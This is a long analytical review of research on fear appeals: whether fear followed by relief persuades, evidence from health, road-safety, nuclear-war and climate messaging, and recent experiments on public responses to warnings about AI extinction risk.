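| Course of fear | Before | After the danger | After the advice | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid beforehand, then relieved | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Frightened and not relieved | 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| Relieved, then frightened again | 3.25 | 0.25 | 3.25 | −3 |
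| Frightened, then relieved | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 3 |

To describe these courses mathematically, researchers fit a growth curve,

fear at time t = a + bt + ct²,

where t is 0, 1 and 2 at the three measurements. The starting level is a, the initial slope is b, and c measures how sharply the line curves. A rise followed by a fall gives a negative c, so the table shows −c, here called the bend. With exactly three ratings, the bend is the middle rating minus the average of the other two. For the fourth person that is 3.25 − 0.25, or 3.

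Shen and Dillard list four conditions for a proper test. Researchers must measure fear at least three times, some people's fear must follow a curve, the curves must differ from person to person, and the analysis must relate each person's curve to how far the message persuaded them. For the last condition, Shen and Dillard used latent growth curve analysis, which estimates the average curve and the differences between individuals in the same model as people's attitudes and intentions.

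The bend is the average of the rise in fear and the later fall, so becoming frightened increases it as much as calming down does. The first two people in the table have the same bend, although one finishes calm and the other terrified. The slope b distinguishes them, but a finding about the bend alone doesn't show that relief caused the persuasion.

### The influenza data

Dillard and Anderson had already collected suitable data for a study published in 2004. They had 361 students at the University of Wisconsin-Madison each read one of two messages about flu. The harsher message used more vivid language and a more personal story. Both ended with the same advice about the benefits of vaccination and how to get a free shot on campus. Most students took about four minutes to read about the danger and two to read the advice.

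Average fear, on a scale from 0 to 4, rose from 0.30 before the message to 1.30 after the description of the danger, then fell to 0.54 after the advice. The harsher message produced a higher peak, but by the end both groups were about equally afraid. So the harsher wording did not leave people with the unrelieved tension that Janis and Feshbach blamed for the failure of their strongest lecture.

In their reanalysis, Shen and Dillard fitted the curve 0.30 + 1.25t − 0.52t². It is flatter than the averages, giving 1.03 and 0.72 at the second and third measurements, perhaps because they estimated it as part of a larger model. Students with more bend had a more favourable attitude to the shot. A student one standard deviation above average in bend scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on attitude, or about a fifth of a point on a 7-point scale. Peak fear had no significant link with attitude,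 but it had a significant link of 0.12 with the rise in students' intentions. Shen and Dillard therefore found support for both claims in the same data, since more fear went with stronger intentions and a rise and fall went with better attitudes.

Both effects are small. Students' belief that getting the shot is effective correlated with attitude at 0.48, more than twice as strongly as peak fear did.

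The published correlations also cast doubt on whether relief mattered. They imply that bend and peak fear correlated at about 0.87, since most students began and ended with little fear, and those whose fear rose highest also had the most sharply curved pattern. Bend correlated with attitude at 0.20 and with the change in intention at 0.18, the same figures as for peak fear. If relief persuades, students who finished calmer should have been more persuaded than others with the same peak fear, but they were only slightly more so. With peak fear held constant, the standardised effect of final fear is −0.03 on attitude (95 percent interval −0.15 to 0.09) and −0.05 on intention (−0.17 to 0.07).

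In Dillard and Anderson's original analysis, too, the rise and peak in fear predicted persuasion much better than the fall did. Shen and Dillard reply that this analysis could cover only half of the curve at a time. Their own model also includes beliefs about threat and efficacy, so the simpler calculation doesn't refute it. But the influenza data are much better evidence that some fear aids persuasion than that relief does.

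Another result is hard to reconcile with the drive model, because the advice seems to have persuaded students without calming them. Shen and Dillard first assumed that a student's belief in the shot's efficacy would affect the fear curve. Their statistical model fitted badly until they dropped that assumption and let the belief affect attitude directly, a change they acknowledge making after seeing the data. Students who believed in the shot were hardly less afraid at the end than those who didn't (a correlation of −0.06).

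Shen and Dillard also split the students by how much they feared needles. In the fitted curves, fear among the needle-fearing students rose to 1.03 and fell to 0.69, while the other students' fear rose to 0.72 and then stayed almost level, also ending at 0.69. The steeper fall among needle-fearing students is surprising because the message ended by recommending an injection. The bend in the curve had an effect on attitude of 0.28 among those who feared needles and a non-significant 0.07 among the rest. Shen and Dillard find the pattern peculiar and suggest that the two groups may regulate their emotions differently. The gap between the two effects may also be partly chance, because one being significant and the other not doesn't establish that they differ.

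### Floss, colonoscopies, tobacco and sugary drinks

Later studies repeated the main result with other topics. In *Threat appeals and persuasion*, a peaked fear curve predicted stronger intentions to floss, but a flatter one did not. The researchers also divided people into two groups by behavioural inhibition, or sensitivity to signs of danger. The curves predicted persuasion about equally well in both groups, so the study does not support Janis's idea that anxious people need a different level of fear.

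Dillard, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Fear Responses to Threat Appeals*, gave 418 people a message recommending screening for colorectal cancer. A rise and fall in fear predicted the intention to have a colonoscopy. Susceptibility and response efficacy worked by shaping this rise and fall, but severity and self-efficacy did not. This fits the drive model better than the influenza data do, because the belief that the remedy works persuaded people partly through their fear. It also resembles the pooled experiments, in which messages did better if they mentioned susceptibility or said that the recommended action works.

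*Threat Appeals* (2017) tested both claims on 259 people who read a message about colonoscopy. Persuasion rose linearly with fear when the researchers compared different people. When they followed each person's fear over time, a rise followed by a fall predicted persuasion. They call this second relationship "curvilinear", but the curve is in fear over time, so the result doesn't support a warning against strong fear.

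*Putting the Fear Back Again (and Within Individuals)* (2017), a web experiment on tobacco warning labels with 454 people, provides the best evidence of harm. As in the other studies, fear that rose and then fell was associated with more persuasion, and also with fewer maladaptive responses, the kind that Witte called fear control. Fear that kept rising was associated with more of these responses and less persuasion. If a steady rise causes people to reject a message, it matters how frightened they are when they finish reading. For example, a reader whose fear peaks at 2 and stays there might respond worse than one whose fear peaks at 4 and ends at 1.

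Reducing fear may not be enough. *Quantifying Emotional Flow* (2023) tracked fear and hope in 620 Americans who read a message against sugary drinks. The researchers found a significant link between changes in emotion and the message's effects only when both fear and hope varied markedly. A leaflet that calms readers by changing the subject might therefore be less effective than one that gives them a reason for hope.

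### Two advertisements about speeding

Growth curve studies of written messages usually have three ratings per person. In a 2004 study that Shen and Dillard describe, Rossiter and Thornton collected ten readings a second. They showed people seven television advertisements against speeding and asked them to turn a dial as their feelings changed. The dial had five steps of tension on one side of neutral and five steps of relief on the other.

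Rossiter and Thornton then chose two advertisements with different patterns of tension. In "Trike", children ride tricycles on a driveway until one steers into the street and a speeding driver hits him. Tension rose and stayed high. In "Pizza", a speeding car hits a pedestrian, a surgeon explains how speed caused the injury, the accident replays in slow motion, and the surgeon recommends driving more slowly. Tension rose and fell twice.

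To measure persuasion, Rossiter and Thornton showed people one of the two advertisements once a week for three weeks and then gave them a simulated driving test with six scenarios. After the third viewing, both groups drove more slowly than people who had seen no advertisement. They report that fear followed by relief lowered young drivers' speeds from the start, while fear without relief raised them at first and lowered them only after heavy repetition, and by a smaller amount.

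The shock advertisement backfired if it made people drive faster than they would have with no advertisement. Rossiter and Thornton suggest that it later began to work because viewers learned to expect the crash, which turned the shock into a pattern of fear and relief. The dial readings fit this explanation, since average tension started to fall near the end of "Trike" on the second and third viewings.

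This study comes closer than the others to showing that relief causes persuasion, because the researchers chose which pattern of tension people saw. But "Pizza" also differs from "Trike" in having a doctor who explains the danger and tells viewers what to do, and either the explanation or the advice could account for its advantage. Different people turned the dial and took the driving test, so nobody knows whether the viewers who felt relief were the ones who slowed down.

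*The effectiveness of threat-only messages versus threat-and-efficacy messages in anti-speeding advertisements* (Thornton and Rossiter, 2004) reports a related experiment that isolated the effect of advice by comparing highly threatening advertisements that were high or low in efficacy. The high-efficacy advertisements led to slower driving, especially among young men who speed, but the difference was not significant across the whole sample.

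This team also studied how long an advertisement keeps its effect. Thornton and Rossiter (2001), in *Advertising Wearout of Shock-Value Anti-Speeding Ads*, found that shock, fear and attention faded with repetition, and that some patterns of fear lost their effect much faster than others. Algie and Rossiter (2010), in *Fear patterns*, recorded young drivers' reactions to 12 road safety commercials and distinguished those that end in relief, partial relief or fear, but did not measure persuasion.

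These patterns might help explain why threatening messages have had so little effect on average in road safety experiments. In *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, such messages had a correlation of only 0.08 with performance in driving simulators and speed tests (−0.06 to 0.21). If advertisements with relief slow drivers down and shock advertisements speed them up, the average effect could be close to zero. The meta-analysis could not test this because too few of its 13 experiments had examined the same influences.

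### Whether relief causes persuasion

In *COVID Suggests that Fear Itself Not Sufficient for Health Messaging*, a 2022 article in Social Science Space, Dillard wrote that a message will fail unless fear both rises and falls. That claim is too strong, because an effect of 0.16 is small enough that many people could have been persuaded even though their fear never fell. Shen and Dillard were more cautious in their published reanalysis, calling their results "more in the nature of a demonstration than a strong empirical generalization".

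Persuasion may also cause relief. A student who decides to get the shot has less to worry about, so the decision could reduce the fear. According to the drive model, the relief then strengthens the decision, but the ratings would look the same if it had no effect. The researchers measured final attitudes at about the same time as final fear, so they cannot tell which changed first. A third factor could also produce both. For example, students who already trusted the campus clinic might calm down quickly and be more willing to get the shot.

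Although these studies track fear within each person, their last step compares different people, testing whether those whose fear rises and falls more are also more persuaded. A stronger design would give each person several messages, some ending in relief and some not, and compare how much each one persuaded that person.

Another way to test relief is to randomly assign people to different endings that give the same advice. Siegenthaler, Ort and Fahr (2021), in *The influence of valence shifts in fear appeals on message processing*, did this with 252 people at a Swiss university. Everyone watched a film of about two minutes on stress at work. It opened with alarming scenes, such as a supervisor calling after hours, then recommended sleep, exercise and regular breaks, with either cheerful music and bright colours or frightening music and dark images. Throughout, viewers moved a slider between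 unpleasant and pleasant.

The cheerful ending improved viewers' mood by 14.5 points out of 100, compared with 2.4 for the dark ending, but it had little effect on persuasion. Intentions to follow the advice correlated at only 0.05 with the type of ending and 0.02 with the improvement in a viewer's mood. Siegenthaler and colleagues emphasise an indirect benefit among highly stressed viewers, whose improved mood was associated with more confidence in the advice and so with stronger intentions. That benefit was 0.09 points on a 5-point scale. The sample was too small to rule out a modest overall advantage for the cheerful ending, and a more pleasant mood is not quite the same as relief from fear. Even so, comparing the endings is a fairer test of relief than the correlations, and it gives the theory little support.

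Repeated questioning could also distort the results. A student who has to rate their fear between the two halves of a leaflet may notice it more, or guess that the researchers expect it to fall. Dillard and colleagues looked for such problems in the colorectal study and judged them negligible. In the Swiss experiment, 72 percent of viewers said that using the slider did not disturb them. So this is probably not a serious objection. One alternative is to ask for a single rating after the message. Dillard and colleagues found that people who gave higher single ratings tended to feel more fear during the message, but the ratings poorly matched the level of either peak or final fear.

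The growth curve studies need independent replication, because Shen, Dillard and their colleagues produced most of them and used similar methods in each. Most of the studies also cover health risks that people can reduce themselves, such as by getting a shot, flossing or booking a colonoscopy.

None of these studies shows that a higher peak does harm. If fear starts at 0 and ends at 1, a peak of 2 gives a bend of 1.5 and a peak of 4 gives a bend of 3.5. The theory therefore predicts that the more frightening message will persuade more, as long as the advice brings fear back down. It predicts trouble only if the advice cannot bring fear down. The influenza study could hardly test whether very strong fear is harder to relieve, because average fear peaked at 1.30 out of 4.

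The clinic should put the free shot and the opening hours after the story of the nineteen-year-old, and check how students feel when they finish reading. It can honestly offer relief because the shot greatly reduces the danger. A writer warning of a danger readers can do little about has a harder choice between leaving them afraid and overstating what their actions can achieve.

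## Warnings about climate change and nuclear war

Most fear research concerns personal remedies, such as flossing or giving up cigarettes, but the remedy for nuclear war is collective. A student who gets a flu shot is safer whatever the other students do. A citizen who is afraid of nuclear war can sign a petition or vote for a different candidate, but this helps only if a great many others do the same, and if it does help, it also protects the people who did nothing.

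People sign petitions to prevent war, although Rogers's 1975 formula implies that they should have almost no motivation to act when a remedy depends on many people. The formula multiplies the threat's severity, its likelihood and the remedy's effectiveness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If one signature has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a war, the product is at most 0.000001, however horrifying the description of the war. Some people sign because they think it is their duty. Others may feel helpless alone but still join in because they believe a movement could succeed, a belief that psychologists call collective efficacy.

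On average, frightening messages about public issues seem to persuade. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.24 (0.02 to 0.45) across 13 samples on environmental or social topics, close to the 0.29 for all topics. The interval is wide, so the true average could be negligible or well above 0.29. Neither average indicates the level of fear at which persuasion might peak.

The remedy for a public danger is sometimes an individual one. In 2001, Meijnders and colleagues showed some people a frightening video about carbon dioxide emissions, then gave everyone arguments for energy-saving light bulbs. The video improved attitudes by 0.46 when the arguments were weak and 0.47 when they were strong, with 40 people in each comparison. People can buy light bulbs on their own, so this result is a poor guide to whether fear would get them to join a march.

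### Fallout shelters and hydrogen bombs

A few early experimenters did ask for political support. Wahrman (1963), in *The Immediate and Delayed Effects of Fear Appeals*, describes a 1956 experiment in which Haefner urged a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, with international inspection. Immediately afterwards, the mild message had changed more minds than the frightening one. Two weeks later, the frightening message still had a significant effect compared with a control group (p < 0.05), while the effect of the mild one fell just short of significance (p < 0.06).

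Wahrman took this as a hint that strong fear might persuade people slowly. But p-values of 0.05 and 0.06 are practically the same evidence. It is safer to conclude that the mild message was more persuasive at first and may have lost that advantage. Haefner also asked about ending the tests in a question that didn't mention inspection, and on that question the two messages did equally well at first. Asking only that question would have produced no evidence that strong fear made the message less persuasive.

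In Wahrman's own experiment, 96 people heard either one tape or a series of tapes about public fallout shelters, which were meant to protect a whole community from radioactive dust. The frightening tapes changed attitudes no more than the mild ones, but they also caused no more discomfort, so the experiment could not test what extra fear does. Listeners who resisted the message tended to say it was not securely based on facts. They may have been defending themselves against fear, but the usefulness of shelters was controversial at the time, and some may simply have found the argument weak.

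In Powell's 1965 study of shelters, some men heard about the threat to themselves, some about the threat to their families, and some about the threat to the nation. According to Boster and Mongeau, each message had a low-fear and a high-fear version, and another group got no message. The table gives Tannenbaum and colleagues' effect sizes, with intervals calculated as if the groups in each comparison were equal in size.

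| Threat to | People | Effect of higher fear (d) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener | 28 | −0.52 | −1.27 to 0.23 |
| The family | 28 | 0.84 | 0.07 to 1.61 |
| The nation | 24 | 0.01 | −0.79 to 0.81 |

The family and listener results differ by 1.36, with an interval from 0.28 to 2.44, so it probably mattered whom the message threatened. The threat to the nation is closest to a danger that affects everyone, and its result is compatible with either a large benefit or a large downturn. Powell measured only attitudes, and none of the messages included an efficacy statement. Boster and Mongeau add that the choice of target changed how afraid people felt. The family message may therefore have worked because it produced a different amount of fear, rather than because men care more about their families than about themselves.

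Another shelter experiment from 1965 also found that threats to the family can persuade. *The Use Of Fear Appeals* describes how Hewgill and Miller played a taped interview to 90 members of a parent-teacher association in Flint, Michigan. The frightening version had 13 statements about injury or death to the listener's spouse and children. It persuaded people more than the mild version when they thought the speaker was a professor of nuclear research. When they thought he was a high school student using material from a term paper, the two versions were equally persuasive, but the frightening version had not made these listeners significantly more anxious.

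### The Day After

In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Overpeck (2012) describes how it led to weeks of news coverage and drew more of the public into the debate over nuclear weapons. The film showed viewers what a nuclear war would be like but gave them no clear way to prevent one, so according to Witte's later theory it should have provoked denial or avoidance.

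Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people believed less strongly that their own political actions could help prevent a nuclear war. They also thought they were less likely to survive one, and were less keen to. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had seen the film.

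In Schofield and Pavelchak's study, people's sense of efficacy fell while their intentions to act rose. This is some evidence against the view that people must feel able to avert a danger before fear can persuade them to act. However, the question about efficacy concerned their own actions, and someone may doubt that their letter to a senator will matter while thinking that a million letters would. Schofield and Pavelchak also measured what people intended to do, not what they later did.

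Another team found no change in support for a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons between 510 Americans telephoned on the evening of the broadcast, before it began, and 418 others telephoned after it ended. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, had predicted that the film would weaken viewers' intention to stop nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering a remedy. In tests of 63 undergraduates before and after the film, those who watched it generally became more negative about nuclear weapons. Students who had not seen it became more favourable towards nuclear warfare, perhaps because the publicity made them think about nuclear war without showing them its effects.

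These findings conflict less than they seem to, because opinions about the freeze, intentions to campaign and a sense of personal efficacy are different outcomes, and a film could easily change one without the others. Someone who already supported a freeze, for example, could decide to join a local group after seeing the film without changing their opinion.

It is harder to tell how much of the change the film caused. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the same changes in people who had not watched it, and suggest that the controversy around the broadcast contributed. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* reports that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch, so in a simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers, some of the confidence that viewers already had would look like an effect of the film. It also reports that watching had no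 detectable effect on attitudes or behaviour.

An experiment in the same research compared three kinds of message about nuclear arms control. One aroused fear, one tried to strengthen people's sense of efficacy, and one only gave information. Men who got the frightening message were less likely to take political action than men who got either of the others, while women who got it were more likely to act. The proposed explanation is that men have learned not to show fear, a "macho" response.

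Tannenbaum and colleagues found a difference in the same direction across all topics. The effect of a fear appeal rose by about 0.03 for every additional 10 percentage points of women in a sample, which implies a gap of about 0.3 between an all-male and an all-female audience. But Powell's largest effect, for threats to the family, came from an all-male sample, so men do not always resist strong warnings about war.

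### Whether the public was numb

By the mid-1980s some peace activists thought they had frightened people enough. Physicians for Social Responsibility had become known for speeches that described, street by street, what a small warhead would do to the audience's town. When a listener interrupted one of these speeches to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?", the group's director, Jane Wales, decided the time for them had passed.

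*Scared stiff* (1986), an article of advice to activists in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws on this experience to make a general argument against frightening people. It holds that most inactive people were neither indifferent nor visibly afraid, but had stopped themselves from feeling anything about nuclear war. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called this state psychic numbing, and the article argues that more fear would only deepen it. It accepts that stronger warnings usually worked better in experiments, but objects that the people in those experiments had cared too little about tetanus or seat belts, whereas people numb to nuclear war were already overwhelmed by the threat.

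The objection is fair, since few experimenters have studied people who were already terrified. The diagnosis is much harder to check. An inactive person who reports little fear might be numb and need reassurance, or might not care and need to be frightened more effectively. Without a way to tell the two apart in advance, an activist can explain any failed speech by saying that the audience was numb. The rise in intentions after *The Day After* also counts against the idea that another vivid reminder would push most Americans deeper into inaction, although the Bulletin described the film as less frightening than people had expected.

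The article's claim about hope has better support. It cites a 1983 study by Tyler and McGraw, who compared antinuclear activists with the general public. The activists thought nuclear war more likely and worried about it more, but they were also more confident that citizens could prevent it and tended to think that citizens had a moral duty to try. Activism may have produced some of this confidence, since campaigners meet other campaigners and sometimes win. The comparison therefore does not show that giving people hope would turn them into activists.

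The Bulletin also distinguishes a danger's severity from its likelihood, and suggests that very severe dangers cause numbness while likely ones cause action. For example, it says campaigns against drunk driving seem to work better when they warn drivers about losing their licence than about losing their life. It acknowledges that the evidence is scanty, but the advice resembles de Hoog and colleagues' prediction that susceptibility affects what people do more than severity does.

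### Frightening pictures and dire endings

Climate campaigners had a similar argument twenty years later. In "Fear Won't Do It" (2009), Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole asked people in Britain how they responded to pictures of climate change. The pictures that made climate change seem most important also tended to make people feel least able to do anything about it. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole concluded that frightening images attract attention but are generally poor at getting people personally involved.

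The paper's title overstates its evidence. The researchers asked people how pictures made them feel, but did not test whether those who saw the frightening ones went on to do less. The pattern resembles the one after *The Day After*, when people felt less able to influence events but became more willing to try.

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire messages could make people doubt climate change. They reasoned that many people believe the world is just, so that good people are rewarded and bad ones punished. A warning that climate change will kill innocent children contradicts this belief, and people can keep the belief by rejecting the warning.

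In Feinberg and Willer's first experiment, 97 students read an article that opened with the same evidence of warming but ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical of global warming after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. In the second experiment, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences that suggested either a just or an unjust world, then all watched dire videos about the climate. Those given the just-world sentences were more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

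The rise in scepticism in the first experiment would be a true backfire, but the two articles differed in more than how frightening they were. Only the hopeful one offered solutions, and a dire article that also described solutions might have done as well or better. The second experiment had no milder message, so it shows who resists dire warnings but not whether milder ones would do better. Its estimate is also very imprecise, because it included only 45 people.

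### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues ran a far larger test, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from a novel. One intervention described the effects of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style meant to arouse negative emotions. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a climate message on social media, and effort on a tedious number-checking task that funded tree planting.

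Of the eleven interventions, the gloomy message increased sharing the most, by 12.1 percent. Making climate change feel closer to home increased belief the most, but by only 2.3 percent. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6 percent. The gloomy message had a smaller effect on both belief and policy support, if it had any. No intervention got people to plant more trees, and several, including the gloomy message, led them to plant fewer.

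An advocate of frightening messages could therefore cite the sharing result, and an opponent the tree result, from the same message in the same experiment. Sharing takes a second, but the tree task took effort, and people who had just worked through an intervention may have been more tired than those who had read a few paragraphs of a novel. Fatigue would also explain why messages that were not frightening reduced planting, so the tree result is weak evidence that gloom itself makes people give up.

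Sharing may still be very useful to a campaign, because each person who passes a message on gives it a new audience. It is less useful if the new audience only passes the message on again. A group that needs people to telephone a legislator would learn more from the tree task, which at least required participants to do something they would rather not do.

The experiment varied the kind of message, not its intensity, so it cannot show whether persuasion falls above some level of fear. The effects were also largely limited to people who were not already climate sceptics.

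### Letters from 2050

Writing to a future generation had raised policy support a little. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested whether receiving a letter would do the same. In a preregistered experiment (with the hypotheses and analysis plan published beforehand), American parents read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. A third of the parents were assigned a formal report. Another third were assigned the same content in an AI-written letter from a person living in 2050, and the rest in a letter that appeared to come from their own child, with the child's name and an avatar the parent had picked.

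The letters increased parents' empathy but had no clear effect on their support for climate policies. On a 7-point scale, empathy with people living in 2050 was 0.63 points higher after the stranger's letter than after the report, and 0.54 points higher after the child's. Support for a package of climate policies differed by −0.01 (−0.20 to 0.18) after the stranger's letter and −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.14) after the child's. These intervals rule out a large effect in either direction. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did was 3 percentage points higher after one letter and 4 points higher after the other, with both intervals running from −2 to about 10.

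The experiment is a weak test of fear, though, because the letters did not make parents more afraid. All three groups read about the same two futures, and only the tone differed. Parents who were more afraid of climate change supported the policies more, by 0.25 points for each point of fear on a 5-point scale, but perhaps only because people who take the danger seriously both fear it and want something done.

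Parents who read a letter rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.42 points for the stranger's letter and 0.30 points for the child's. Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that contrasting two futures in one message may make the better one seem out of reach. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the report also described both futures. Something about hearing from a person who lives in the good future must have made it harder to believe in, perhaps because the letter seemed artificial.

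The comparison is also less reliable than random assignment suggests, because the researchers kept only parents who opened both scenarios, as planned. This left 1,654 of the 2,422 who had passed the other checks, with 659 in the report group, 515 in the stranger's letter group and 480 in the child's letter group. If the three groups started out equal, about 82 percent of parents opened both scenarios in the report group, compared with 64 percent for the stranger's letter and 59 percent for the child's. Some parents may have found a letter from their grown-up child upsetting or silly and stopped reading. Those who stayed were probably more receptive, so a letter sent to every parent might do worse than the report.

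### How close these cases are to extinction

Nuclear war resembles extinction from AI more closely than climate change does. Nuclear war and AI both threaten nearly everyone, and preventing either is up to governments and a few large organisations. A person worried about the climate can insulate a house or eat less meat and feel that this helps a little, but can do nothing similar about a missile or an AI system that someone else is building.

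The nuclear campaigners also made a demand that anyone could understand, that both sides stop building weapons. According to the Bulletin, the freeze campaign drew in millions of new activists in 1982 because it gave them credible hope, but by 1985 many had lost that hope and some had become inactive again. If that is right, participation rose and fell with people's belief in the remedy, while the frightening facts stayed much the same. Those who warn of extinction can make a similar demand, for a halt or for regulation, and may depend just as much on whether people think it could succeed.

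But Americans in 1983 already knew that nuclear weapons could kill them. Surveys found that people pictured a nuclear war as complete destruction and did not expect to survive it, though they thought it somewhat unlikely. A harsher description could not have made it seem much worse. Many people who hear that AI could kill everyone have no precedent like Hiroshima to think of, and may doubt that it could happen at all. For them, Higbee's worry applies more strongly than it did to nuclear war, because describing a more terrible outcome may make the warning harder to believe.

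Climate change is the better comparison for that problem, since campaigners have had to argue that the danger is real, and to do so in a country where belief in it follows party lines. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its early users, argued that opinions about AI's dangers were still weak and did not yet divide people by party. Where that is still true, a warning could change more minds than most climate messages do, but a badly judged one could also do more damage.

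## Tests of AI extinction warnings on the public

Research on fallout shelters and climate videos provides only indirect evidence about extinction warnings. Since about 2023, several teams have tested warnings about AI directly, using articles, headlines, videos and, in one case, a public lecture. Most asked whether such warnings work at all or which of AI's dangers to talk about, and very few asked how frightening a warning should be.

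Some designs also give stronger evidence than others. If researchers randomly give some people a warning and others nothing, any later difference between the groups is probably due to the warning, and the researchers can see whether it backfired. If everyone gets the warning and answers questions before and after it, people may change their answers for other reasons, such as guessing what the researchers hope to find. If people only choose between warnings, the researchers learn which one they prefer, but not whether any of them persuades.

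### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups for a dissertation on AI risk. Three groups each read an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or because they got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article highlighted promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. The fourth group, the control, read no article.

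The fear article raised ratings of extinction risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2 percent of the control group gave the highest rating, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fear article. If the four groups were equal in size, the interval for this gap runs from about 3 to 11 percentage points. The fear article also cut the share who gave the lowest rating to a third of the control group's share. If many readers had protected themselves by denying the danger, that share should have risen.

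Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which limited how much it raised perceived risk. This fits Higbee's suggestion that a more terrible danger may seem less likely. But the loss of credibility was too small to cancel the effect of the fear.

The effect on policy support depended on the policy. One question was whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support compared with the control group, so none backfired on this question. Support was highest after the hope article, but the three did not differ significantly. With about 300 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two articles is about ±0.16 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage for any of them.

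Johanna found that people who felt more afraid were more likely to support regulation. The hope article caused less fear, but it seems to have made up for this by being more credible and by persuading readers that regulation would work. That belief is response efficacy, which Bigsby and Albarracín advise writers always to include.

The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support rose with fear and fell with hope. The link with hope makes sense, because someone who thinks others are already reducing the risk has less reason to want a pause.

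The mixed article comes closest to the rise and fall in fear that should be most persuasive under the drive model. Contrary to the model's prediction, it was not the most effective article at raising perceived risk or support for regulation or a pause. However, Johanna asked about emotions only once, after the article, so the results don't show whether readers' fear fell in the second half.

Compared with the control group, people who read either the fear article or the hope article said they were more likely to look for information about AI's risks and to start a conversation about them in the next six months. These effects were small, and they were on intentions rather than behavior. Still, people who wanted to avoid a frightening subject would be unlikely to plan to read more about it.

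Johanna calls the work "highly imperfect", with too many tests, too few firm hypotheses and some uncertainty about which statistical analysis to use. It also used only one article of each kind. If the hope article was better written, for example, that could explain some of its advantage in credibility. The links between emotions and opinions may only reflect how worried people already were.

### Extinction in the headlines

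The largest experiments come from the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three experiments between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the prose would be similar across groups.

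Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They found no consistent evidence of this. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a 10-point scale. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, with an interval from about −0.18 to 0.40, which excludes a drop as large as the one in the second experiment.

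The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rating rose by 0.28 points on a 5-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a 10-point scale, but the 0.31-point rise on it was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

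These results are evidence against a backfire, at least for belief in the danger. Feinberg and Willer found that a dire climate article made some students more sceptical of global warming, but people who saw the extinction headlines were, on average, somewhat more convinced of the danger than people who saw no headlines. However, the difference was small, at a quarter of a point, and five headlines are a milder warning than an article on how everyone might die. Participants were also asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem, and someone could agree that AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one. Hoes and Gilardi recognised this and added separate questions on likelihood and impact.

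People can believe in a danger without supporting a remedy. Hoes and Gilardi invited some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on the ratings.

### A packet of doomsday articles

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", affects how people see it. They gave most of their 815 American participants neutral explanatory articles. To check that one reading session could change opinions at all, they gave the other 97 a longer warning, a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms. According to one excerpt, AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

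After reading the packet, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 147,324, meaning the data are 147,324 times more probable if opinions changed than if they did not. People also became less confident that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The result was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question of the three closest to the point of an extinction warning.

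Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, but they compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers and not with the people who read neutral articles. This weakens the result on safety testing, because they asked different questions about it before and after the packet, and the later questions might simply have led to gloomier answers. Comparing the change with the change among readers of neutral articles would have shown whether they did. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

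If confidence in testing really did fall, the packet lowered response efficacy while raising alarm. Beck and Frankel's theory allows for this, since a harsher message can persuade readers that nothing will help. For a campaign that wants mandatory safety tests, this loss of confidence could offset some of the warning's benefit. A campaign for a halt might gain, because people who doubt that testing works have more reason to want development to stop.

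### Opinions before and after a warning

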